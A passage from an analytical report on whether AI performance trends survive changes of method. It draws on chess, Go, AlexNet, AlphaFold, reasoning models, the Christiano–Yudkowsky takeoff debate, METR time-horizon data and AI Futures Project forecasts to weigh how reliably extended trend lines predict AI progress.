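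Heavier use of agents has not yet produced an equally large gain in capability. Agent work per OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, yet OpenAI's index is growing only slightly faster than Epoch's. Research done with agents may take months to reach a finished model. But staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that overall progress would probably lag behind measures of activity such as agent workdays.

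### Data that would establish a second break

The evidence does not yet establish a second break in the frontier record. A break is likely at Anthropic on checkable tasks, but its size is uncertain. Elsewhere, the 1.4-fold estimate, OpenAI's slightly steeper index and Epoch's straight line are all consistent with a modest acceleration or none.

Public scores alone should reveal a lasting acceleration by late 2027. If progress ran at 1.4 times the old rate, scores would rise an extra 5.6 points in a year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is almost 7 points wide. After two years the difference would be about 11 points. Analysts could then repeat Epoch AI's comparison of rival curves, with the date of the bend fixed in advance at October 2025, and see whether the bent line predicts later models better than the straight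 one. However, the tests they would use are becoming less reliable, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Companies could answer this sooner by publishing scores for unreleased models on a common index, along with the date each model finished training. To measure progress on real work, OpenAI or Google could test models from early 2025 on the same stored research tasks that current agents attempt. This would supply the missing data for the period before October 2025 and keep the mix of tasks constant.

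Evidence about the cause is harder to obtain. McCandlish has promised an analysis by Anthropic of its own pace, which could help if it includes the data behind the 80% estimate. A more direct test would compare similar research projects done with and without agents, measuring how much each improved the model rather than how much code it produced.

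## Why a record can stay smooth while the methods change

When neural networks were adopted, the trend in chess ratings barely changed, but the lowest error rate in image recognition fell by more than a third in one contest. Four mechanisms could keep a record smooth through a change of method. A rival method may be almost as good by the time progress with the old one slows, inputs such as computing power may grow steadily regardless of method, competing groups may make small gains before anyone can make a large one, or the organisers may change the test. Each mechanism fails under certain conditions. Most of those conditions were absent in chess and several were present in computer Go, so we cannot tell from these fields which mechanism matters most.

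### A record is a maximum

A frontier record shows only the best score, so a new method has no effect on it until it beats the old one, even if researchers have worked on the new method for years. In 2011, for example, deep networks cut the error of a simple speech recogniser by a third, but the best published scores did not jump. When a new method takes the lead, the record switches from the old method's curve to the new one's. If both curves are smooth, the record can bend at that point but cannot jump.

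In an invented example, methods A, B and C improve along S-shaped curves:

score = L / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/s)),

where t is the year, L the highest score the method can reach, m the year in which it gets halfway there, and s a number that is larger for slower climbs. A has L = 40, m = 3 and s = 3. B has L = 70, m = 9 and s = 4, and C has L = 100, m = 15 and s = 5.

| Year | A | B | C | Record | Record if C is late and fast |
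|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 29 | 22 | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| 9 | 35 | 35 | 23 | 35 | 35 |
| 12 | 38 | 48 | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| 15 | 39 | 57 | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| 18 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| 21 | 40 | 67 | 77 | 77 | 67 |
| 24 | 40 | 68 | 86 | 86 | 68 |
| 25 | 40 | 69 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

The record rises by about 3 points a year. A straight line from its value in year 0 to its value in year 24 stays within 4 points of the record throughout, although the leading method changes twice. Method C takes the lead between years 17 and 18 and already scores over 60 when it first appears on the graph.

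Suppose researchers take up C nine years later, and it then improves along the same curve. The record stalls, reaching 68 in year 24 instead of 86, until C takes the lead in year 28. The record then climbs by nearly 4 points a year, so the delay produces a stall and a change in slope but no jump.

To cause a jump, C also has to improve quickly once work on it begins. The last column shows the record if C is nine years late and climbs ten times as fast (m = 24, s = 0.5). The record gains 20 points in a single year, more than it ordinarily gains in six, and reaches the level it would have had without the delay. A late method can climb this fast if the computing power and data it needs have been accumulating in the meantime. AlexNet seems to be an example, since its design differed little from networks of the 1990s. The record also jumps when a company develops a method in private and publishes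 only the finished version.

This mechanism therefore fails if no rival is nearly as good as the old method when the old method slows. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks rivals usually do appear in time. In a September 2021 conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said that whether a new method arrives abruptly depends on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal. He thought they build it somewhat before. For Go, he would extend the trend of each competing method and estimate where the lines cross. That requires scores for methods that are still behind, which a frontier record leaves out.

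A smooth record is also poor evidence that a change of method was unimportant. In a later published conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought the transformer was not very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky replied that the same was probably true of an early technique for training deep networks, but that nobody could duplicate modern results using only the older parts of the technology.

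### Steadily growing inputs

Growth in computing power, money and staff could also carry a trend through a change of method. In a simple model,

score = a × log₂(inputs) + b,

where a is the number of points a method gains each time inputs double and b is its starting level. If inputs double every year, the score rises by a points a year. The trend then keeps its slope only if the new method has about the same a as the old one. If the old method gains 50 points per doubling and the new one gains 80, the record bends upwards when the new one takes over, even though inputs are growing no faster.

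Chess fits the version of the model in which old and new methods gain equally from extra computing. In one enthusiast's tests, the neural engine Leela gained strength from it about as steadily as classical engines did. In Go, programs built on hand-written knowledge gained almost nothing from faster processors, while Monte Carlo tree search gained a lot. Programs improved faster after the switch to tree search in 2006. Word prediction is harder to reconcile with the model. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as experiments from 2025 suggest, the record should have bent upwards, but the analysis of 230 language models found no clear bend.

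The other condition is that inputs grow steadily, which did not happen in Go. In another September conversation, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that people had invested extremely little in Go before AlphaGo. He first estimated that DeepMind's later programs were five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised his best guess to about ten years after working through the company's ratings. He attributed about three handicap stones of the lead to computing power.

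Yudkowsky pointed out that even if Go strength is a smooth function of spending, the record can still rise sharply over time, because a rich company can arrive and spend far more than anyone before it. Christiano agreed that his own view predicts faster gains wherever people have spent little so far, but he expected AI to become a field where rivals had together invested trillions of dollars in research. Spending may well explain the Go record, but that explanation would not have helped a forecaster who did not also foresee how much DeepMind would spend.

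Christiano suggested accounting for inputs by measuring either how quickly the computing needed for a fixed task falls or how the quality of results changes with fixed resources. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Researchers have since made such measurements for image classifiers and language models, but in the formulas they fit, they mostly assumed that algorithms improve at a constant rate. In chess, software accounted for more than half of the rating gains between 2001 and 2021, so growing computing power cannot fully explain why that trend stayed smooth.

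### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's main argument for smooth progress is about competition. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in the first September transcript, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest effects to transforming the world.) He expects investors to fund the weaker system first. If a developer could raise some sum to train a system able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world.

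By November 2021 he had reduced the argument to two claims, which he described as typically rather than always true:

- If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump would be surprising, and most of the progress will not come from such jumps.
- If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it.

Competition splits large gains in a frontier record into smaller ones. A group with a finished new method might beat the record by 20 points, but in a crowded field another group will probably have already published a rough version that beat it by 3. Competition won't smooth the record if few groups are trying or if a rough version of the method gives no gain.

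Christiano accepts that small fields can progress suddenly. He told Cotra and Yudkowsky that innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow, with fewer large surprises. To illustrate growing competition, he ranked five examples from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from very little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these, and agreed with Yudkowsky that his own view depends on something like this assumption.

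Yudkowsky and Christiano tested the argument on EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought it might falsify Christiano's view. The writer Gwern had estimated that a version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program, would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was not shocking, though he suspected the true figure was higher. The record on this test had belonged to a much smaller academic group, never to MuZero. By Christiano's count, progress was both large and faster than the earlier trend on eight of 27 games.

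Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would count a large jump as evidence against his view or excuse it because few people had worked on the problem. Christiano accepted neither option, replying that a jump becomes steadily less likely as more people work on a measure, and that one event he had given a 10% chance could not refute his view. This is reasonable, but it means single cases can hardly test the argument. A proper test would compare how often jumps happen in fields with many researchers and fields with few. The AI Impacts survey of 38 trends comes closest, but its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

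### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that gradual inputs and close precursors need not give gradual results. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k new neutrons. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. An hour before the first reactor worked, its builders had one that was almost critical, but it was of little use as a source of power.

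His other examples come from business and evolution. He knows of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the moon. He counts AlphaGo as another such example.

Christiano's essay argues that the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence that AI will improve abruptly. Evolution was not selecting animals for their usefulness, and features that nobody is optimising often change abruptly, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that history might not repeat itself. He argues that evolution produced wide general ability through a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain, so AI developers could find such a change too. He says his 2013 report, *Intelligence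 Explosion Microeconomics*, used such history to put limits on estimates of how ability grows with investment, and he faults Christiano for assuming smooth growth without a similar analysis.

For performance records, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Engineers could raise k, the neutron multiplication factor, smoothly while the reactor's power changed enormously, so whether progress looks abrupt depends on which quantity someone plots. Christiano's argument applies best to measures that many people are trying to improve, while many of Yudkowsky's examples concern the effects of those improvements. A benchmark could rise steadily through a change of method while the systems' usefulness changed suddenly, which would fit both views.

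AlphaFold is a harder case for Christiano. Entrants in the protein contest were competing on prediction accuracy, but the best median score on the hardest targets still rose by 28 points between 2018 and 2020. Yudkowsky attributes this to DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many existing pieces. If he is right, one group can still make a large gain in a crowded field.

Christiano's view also does not imply that a trend will continue unchanged. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting the rate of growth to increase further, without a sudden change in either the level or the rate. A record could therefore steepen year after year and still be continuous in his sense. Several of the curves that Epoch AI fitted to language models steepen in this way.

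### Changing the test

Smooth trends may also come partly from the choice of measure. When Christiano described the lead of DeepMind's programs in handicap stones, Yudkowsky objected that someone might have searched afterwards for a unit that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that he had posted a Go graph from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo. This is a good answer for that graph, but Yudkowsky also worried more generally that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry that has one.

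He made a partial exception for world economic output, which he considers a natural measure rather than a selected one. He thinks it is smooth because it adds up a huge number of things, and bottlenecks elsewhere limit the effect of a jump in any one of them. Pooled benchmark scores can similarly hide a jump in one component, although they have no such bottlenecks.

Organisers sometimes make a test harder because the best systems have nearly mastered it. This leaves room for further gains, which keeps a trend going, but it also lowers scores and can hide a burst of progress. In speech recognition, the 2004 test used harder calls, which hid enough progress to make a forecast for 2015 look accurate.

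Revising a test does not always smooth the trend. When METR scored the same models on its old and new task suites, growth since 2023 looked faster on the new one. If organisers do not revise a test, the trend stops, as it did when the ImageNet contest ended.

### Comparing the mechanisms with the cases

| Mechanism | Cases that met the condition | Cases that did not | Does the outcome agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
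| A rival is nearly as good when the old method slows | Chess | Go before AlphaGo, speech recognition | Yes: chess stayed smooth, and the others stalled and then sped up |
| Inputs grow steadily and both methods use them equally well | Chess, as far as anyone has tested | Go in 2006 and 2015 | Yes, but word prediction is unclear |
| Many groups compete | Chess, image recognition, protein structure | Go | Partly: AlexNet and AlphaFold departed from the trend in open contests |
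| Organisers revise the test | Speech recognition, METR's time horizons | Image recognition | Partly: revision hid progress in speech but steepened METR's trend |

The agreement about rival methods is partly circular, because the clearest sign that a rival method arrived late is usually the stall itself. Go offers some independent evidence, since programmers began adding deep networks only in late 2014, more than two years after the best programs had stopped improving. In speech recognition, it is unclear whether deep networks could have worked much earlier than 2011 or needed more computing power first.

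Chess met the first three conditions at once, so its smooth record doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Go met none of them before 2015. The conditions tend to occur together because a valuable problem attracts many groups, their budgets grow, and some of them start early on alternatives. There are too few cases to vary one condition while holding the other two fixed.

Protein structure prediction comes closest to separating them. The record rose abruptly even though many groups entered the contest, so having many competitors does not guarantee smooth progress by itself. But Christiano also cares about money and effort, and the contest's scores don't measure budgets. He could argue that the field was still an innovation rather than an industry.

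Language models are a more demanding test, because by 2024 they had many competitors and very large budgets. Reasoning models brought no large jump, as Christiano would expect, but the trend became steeper. Competition and spending may therefore be better at preventing jumps than at keeping the rate of progress constant. Faster growth in inputs could explain part of the steepening, since developers had spent little on reinforcement learning before then and could increase it quickly. Researchers can't tell from frontier scores whether this happened or whether the new method gains more from each doubling of inputs. To find out, they would need to train both kinds of model at several matched budgets, including versions too weak to set a record.

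## What the past cases support about the next change of method

The argument for extending today's trends through the next change of method has four steps:

1. Researchers have replaced the main method behind the best systems before.
2. The performance trends continued when they did.
3. The next change will resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. So today's trends will probably continue through the next change.

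Programmers have replaced the main method before, in chess and image recognition, and twice in Go. Records kept rising through these changes without a jump equal to ten or more years of progress, but mostly not at the same rate. There are only a handful of cases, and several share one cause, so they cannot give a reliable probability for what will happen at the next change. They do support the weaker claim that the best scores will rise further sooner or later, at a rate the old trend may not predict.

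### Whether the trends continued

The table covers eight full or partial changes of method. A forecast is "too pessimistic" if the systems did better than the old trend implied.

| Change of method | Jump of ten years or more | Rate of progress afterwards | Forecast from the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, neural evaluation | No | Not faster | About right |
| Go, tree search | No | Faster | Depends on which early rate one uses |
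| Go, neural networks | No | Much faster | Right from 2011, too pessimistic from 2015 |
| Image recognition, convolutional networks | Unclear | Faster | Too pessimistic |
| Speech recognition, deep networks | No | Faster, after a stall | Too optimistic |
| Word prediction, transformer | No | Unclear | Not tested |
| Protein structure, AlphaFold | Unclear | Unclear | Too pessimistic |
| Language models, reasoning | No | Faster | Too pessimistic |

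Six of the eight trends survived in the sense that they had no ten-year jump, and none clearly failed. Chess is the only trend that clearly kept its old rate, and the only one that passes a forecast test at every reasonable cutoff. Five trends became steeper. The claim that trends survive changes of method is therefore supported by six cases or one, depending on what "survive" means.

The cases in the no-jump column are less reassuring for short forecasts. AlphaZero, AlphaGo, AlexNet, the transformer, AlphaFold and the first reasoning models could each have brought a jump worth about two years of progress, enough to make a three-year forecast badly wrong.

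The judgment of whether a trend survived a change of method can also change as data arrive. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2023 as since 2019, with a difference of no more than 11%. Those data already included the first reasoning models, so the trend seemed to have survived them. Ten months later, METR's new task suite gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole period.

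METR's change of tasks explains part of that difference, but its confidence intervals are a poor guide to how much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the new doubling time lies within the old suite's interval, but that interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, their estimates should have agreed more closely than the interval suggests.

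### Laplace's rule under different counts

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a count of past successes into a probability for the next trial. It assumes that every trial succeeds with the same unknown chance p, that trials are independent, and that before seeing any data one considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k successes in n trials, a value of p deserves weight in proportion to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the probability that it would produce that record. The average of p under these weights is

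chance of success next time = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no data the answer is one half.

The next table applies the rule to the eight changes of method, leaving out cases whose verdict is unclear.

| What counts as survival | How to count changes | n | k | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ten-year jump | Eight changes above | 6 | 6 | 88% |
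| Same rate of progress | Eight changes above | 6 | 1 | 25% |
| Same rate of progress | Four smaller changes added | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Same rate of progress | Related changes merged | 4 | 1 | 33% |

The four smaller changes are GoogLeNet, ResNet, better rules for which moves classical chess engines skip, and the tuning of those engines' evaluation over large numbers of test games. By the definition used here, they are improvements within a method. Counting them as changes of method doubles the estimated chance that the next trend keeps its rate, from 25% to 50%, without adding information about what happens when researchers replace a method. Counting ten more such improvements, all with steady progress, would raise it to 73%.

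A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the definition before looking at the results, but the definition has to match the event being forecast. If the next change will probably be as modest as the move from AlexNet to ResNet, smooth improvements within a method are the right comparison. If developers replace language models altogether, AlexNet itself is a closer comparison.

### One cause behind several cases

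Researchers learned to train large neural networks on graphics processors with large amounts of data, and as this technique spread from field to field, it produced the changes in speech recognition, image recognition and Go, and much of AlphaFold's improvement. Laplace's rule treats these changes as separate trials, even though they share a cause.

Merging speech, images and Go into one event leaves four usable cases: that event, tree search in Go, neural evaluation in chess, and reasoning models. This raises the estimate only to 33% but makes it less certain. Under the rule's assumptions, the 90% range for p is 5% to 52% with one survival in six cases, and 8% to 66% with one in four. Counting chess separately is also debatable. Its neural networks are part of the same development as the merged event, though Stockfish's version runs on ordinary processors. If chess is merged too, the event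 can't be counted as simply a survival or a break, because the chess ratings stayed on trend while progress in the other records sped up.

The same problem affects the wider history of technology. AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities in its 38 trends, but only 63 distinct events produced them, so the count of discontinuities overstates the number of separate surprises.

Laplace's rule also assumes that a trend is equally likely to survive every change of method, but the cases suggest that the chance depends on the state of the field. Language-model developers already have the budgets and competitors that Go programmers lacked before DeepMind arrived, which is a reason to expect a smaller break than in Go. That reason is not strong, because their trend still became steeper when reasoning models appeared.

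### Which records analysts can study

To test whether a trend survives a change of method, analysts need a measure that was used both before and after the change, and few measures were. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon master each new benchmark, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones.

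MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, shows how quickly a test can run out of room to measure progress. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. The top score rose more than 42 points in the first three years and fewer than 4 in the next two. Anyone who used MMLU to test whether reasoning models broke the trend would find a slowdown caused by the test's upper limit.

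A sudden jump above the trend can bring scores so close to a measure's maximum that it stops being useful. AlphaFold's scores left little room for later gains, and the ImageNet contest ended five years after AlexNet. Chess ratings have no maximum, which helps explain why they lasted for decades. Long records may therefore over-represent fields where progress was steady enough to keep the measure useful.

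Selection also works in the opposite direction, because dramatic cases attract attention. AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events in 37 trends that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

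*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rough idea of how much this selection inflated the rate. Its survey of 50 technologies found 12 with big discontinuities. If closer investigation confirmed a third of these as large and robust, 4 of the 50 would qualify, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts study. The one-third is a guess, but a fourfold difference is large enough to matter. This report includes AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold partly because they were surprising, so its share of AI trends that bent may also be too high.

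These two effects bias the tally in opposite directions, and there is no good way to measure either. A better sample would start from a list of benchmarks that existed at some past date, chosen without knowing the results, and follow all of them, including those that researchers dropped. Second Thoughts gives an example of what it might contain. Someone in 2013 could have estimated speech recognition scores for 2015 fairly well, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

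### Whether an extended trend is a cautious forecast

A more modest argument is that trends often break, but most past breaks have been upward. Image classifiers, protein predictors and language models did better than the old trend predicted, and Go programs did better than forecasts made in early 2015. On this argument, extending a trend gives a cautious estimate that, if wrong, is probably too low.

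But the past cases were bound to look this way, because they include only successful changes. Frontier records cannot fall, so a new technique that turns out worse never enters the list, which therefore leaves out most of the ways a new method could disappoint.

Progress falls short of the trend before the change of method, when the old method has stopped improving and nothing has replaced it. A forecaster who extended the previous two years of progress in Go in mid-2011 would have expected programs to reach 9 dan on the KGS server by mid-2013. In September 2015 the best public programs were still strong amateurs, at 6 dan on that server. In speech recognition, the best error rate in 2015 was nearly four times what the adjusted trend up to 2004 implied, even though deep networks had arrived by then and progress had resumed.

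The accuracy of a forecast made before a stall depends on both the stall and the recovery. Suppose a record rises by 10 points a year, stands still for four years, and then rises by 15 points a year under a new method. When the new method arrives, the record is 40 points below the old trend line, and it needs eight more years to catch up. A forecast that extended the old line would be too high for any date in those twelve years, even though the change of method was itself an upward break.

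How cautious an extended trend line is also depends on the period it is fitted to. METR's seven-month doubling time proved cautious in 2025 because it averaged over slow years. Forecasters who now extend the rate since 2024 are using the fastest period on record. If part of that rate came from a burst of spending on reinforcement learning, their forecasts are not cautious.

### Forecasts that the faster rate will fade

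In early 2026 one forecaster predicted that METR's time horizon, which was doubling about every three and a half months, would slow during 2026 and return to its old seven-month rate in 2027. The prediction relies on a limit to spending. Companies used little computing for reinforcement learning when they began training reasoning models, so they could multiply it many times without greatly enlarging their total budgets. If, for illustration, reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 31% after two years. It would reach 100% a little over three years in, after which it could grow no faster than the total.

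If the forecaster is right, the change of method will have produced a temporary speed-up that looks like a slow jump in hindsight. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, against 3.4 at the old rate. Horizons would then be about eleven times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it, and would grow at the old rate again from there.

Critics of the idea that AI is now accelerating its own development argue that laboratories are scaling up methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low spending. They also note that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding agents gave researchers much help. This objection fits the 2024 break well but explains less about Anthropic's second speed-up after October 2025, if that is real. METR ruled out faster growth in total training compute as the cause of the second speed-up, though a company can also get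 more from the same total by moving compute between kinds of training.

By contrast, forecasters who watched new models through 2026 mostly came to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again after the author had raised them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

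This choice has a large effect on dates. In the online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter projected that the 80% horizon, doubling every 125 days, would reach month-long tasks in February 2029. That is nearly nine doublings after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the older rate of one doubling every 207 days, the same growth would take until early 2031.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by autumn 2026. Epoch's line through the best public scores was still straight in September, and METR's November estimate was one doubling every 3.6 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier level. He also reports that Kokotajlo had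 given about a 4% chance to acceleration of the kind METR found.

These results are stronger evidence against a slowdown in 2026 than against one in 2027. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

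### The AI Futures Project's assumptions

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group uses three measures to estimate how much more capable AI has to become: METR's time horizon, revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

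In the simplest version of the uplift method, the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would be reached in about May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as the group's corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date would be November 2027.

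All three forecasting methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when the concern is a change in AI methods. The full model links each measure to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It assumes that the ECI rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with the scale set so that the index now gains 15 points a year. New AI methods therefore enter the forecast as part of a smooth improvement in algorithms. If a new method brought a burst of progress, or the current one stopped producing gains, all three estimates would be wrong.

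The forecasters allow for this to some extent by adjusting the model's results themselves. Lifland moves his forecast later to account for unknown mistakes in the model. He did the same with an earlier version, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when he preferred 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

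AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved by years as its assumptions changed. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups in research before that point. According to Zvi, Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. A simpler model by Kwa from February 2026, listed in the index of METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. These forecasts concern different milestones, but the changes within one group show how strongly the date depends on the assumed rate of research, which can't be inferred from past changes of method.

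### A forecast with a possible change of method

A forecaster can estimate the present rate, the chance of a new method and the size of its effects separately. The following example uses the AI Futures Project's starting values for August 2026, an ECI of 161 and a gain of 15 points a year. The chances and effects of a new method are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose the present trend has a 30% chance of breaking in any two-year period, so the chance of a break within four years is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. For simplicity, suppose also that any break comes halfway through the forecast period. It takes one of three equally likely forms: a new method adds 6 points at once, about as much as OpenAI's o1-mini did, and leaves the rate of improvement unchanged; a new method adds 6 points and doubles the rate; or the old method stalls before a successor arrives.

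| Outcome | Chance by August 2028 | Score then | Chance by August 2030 | Score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rate continues | 70% | 191 | 49% | 221 |
| Jump, then the same rate | 10% | 197 | 17% | 227 |
| Jump, then double the rate | 10% | 212 | 17% | 257 |
| Stall with no successor yet | 10% | 176 | 17% | 191 |
| Average | | 192 | | 223 |

The average of the four outcomes is only one or two points above the simple extension of the trend, because the upward and downward breaks nearly cancel. The uncertainty increases much more than the average does. If yearly gains vary by 4 points around their average, and the present rate is estimated from only two years of data, Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives a typical error of 8 points after two years and 14 after four. Adding the spread between the four outcomes raises these to about 12 and 24, so allowing for a change of method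 increases the typical error by nearly half at two years and by about 70% at four.

A forecaster who separates the jump from the rate can also revise them separately. If a new model scores 6 points above the line, the forecaster can restart the line from that score at once, but should wait for several more releases before changing the slope, since one high score fits a jump and a faster rate equally well. The forecaster could also split the 15 points a year into two or more rates, as Epoch AI did when it fitted reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, but only once enough models of the new kind exist.

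The forecast also depends on which inputs keep growing. Suppose growth in training compute supplies half of the 15 points and better algorithms supply the other half. If companies stopped increasing training compute in August 2026 and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the index would reach 176 in August 2028, as it would in the stall, without any change of method. In practice, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test ideas.

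The AI Futures Project, for example, states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. That assumption matters in late 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump do not. If the companies do slow down, the index could fall below the forecast even though no method has stopped producing gains.
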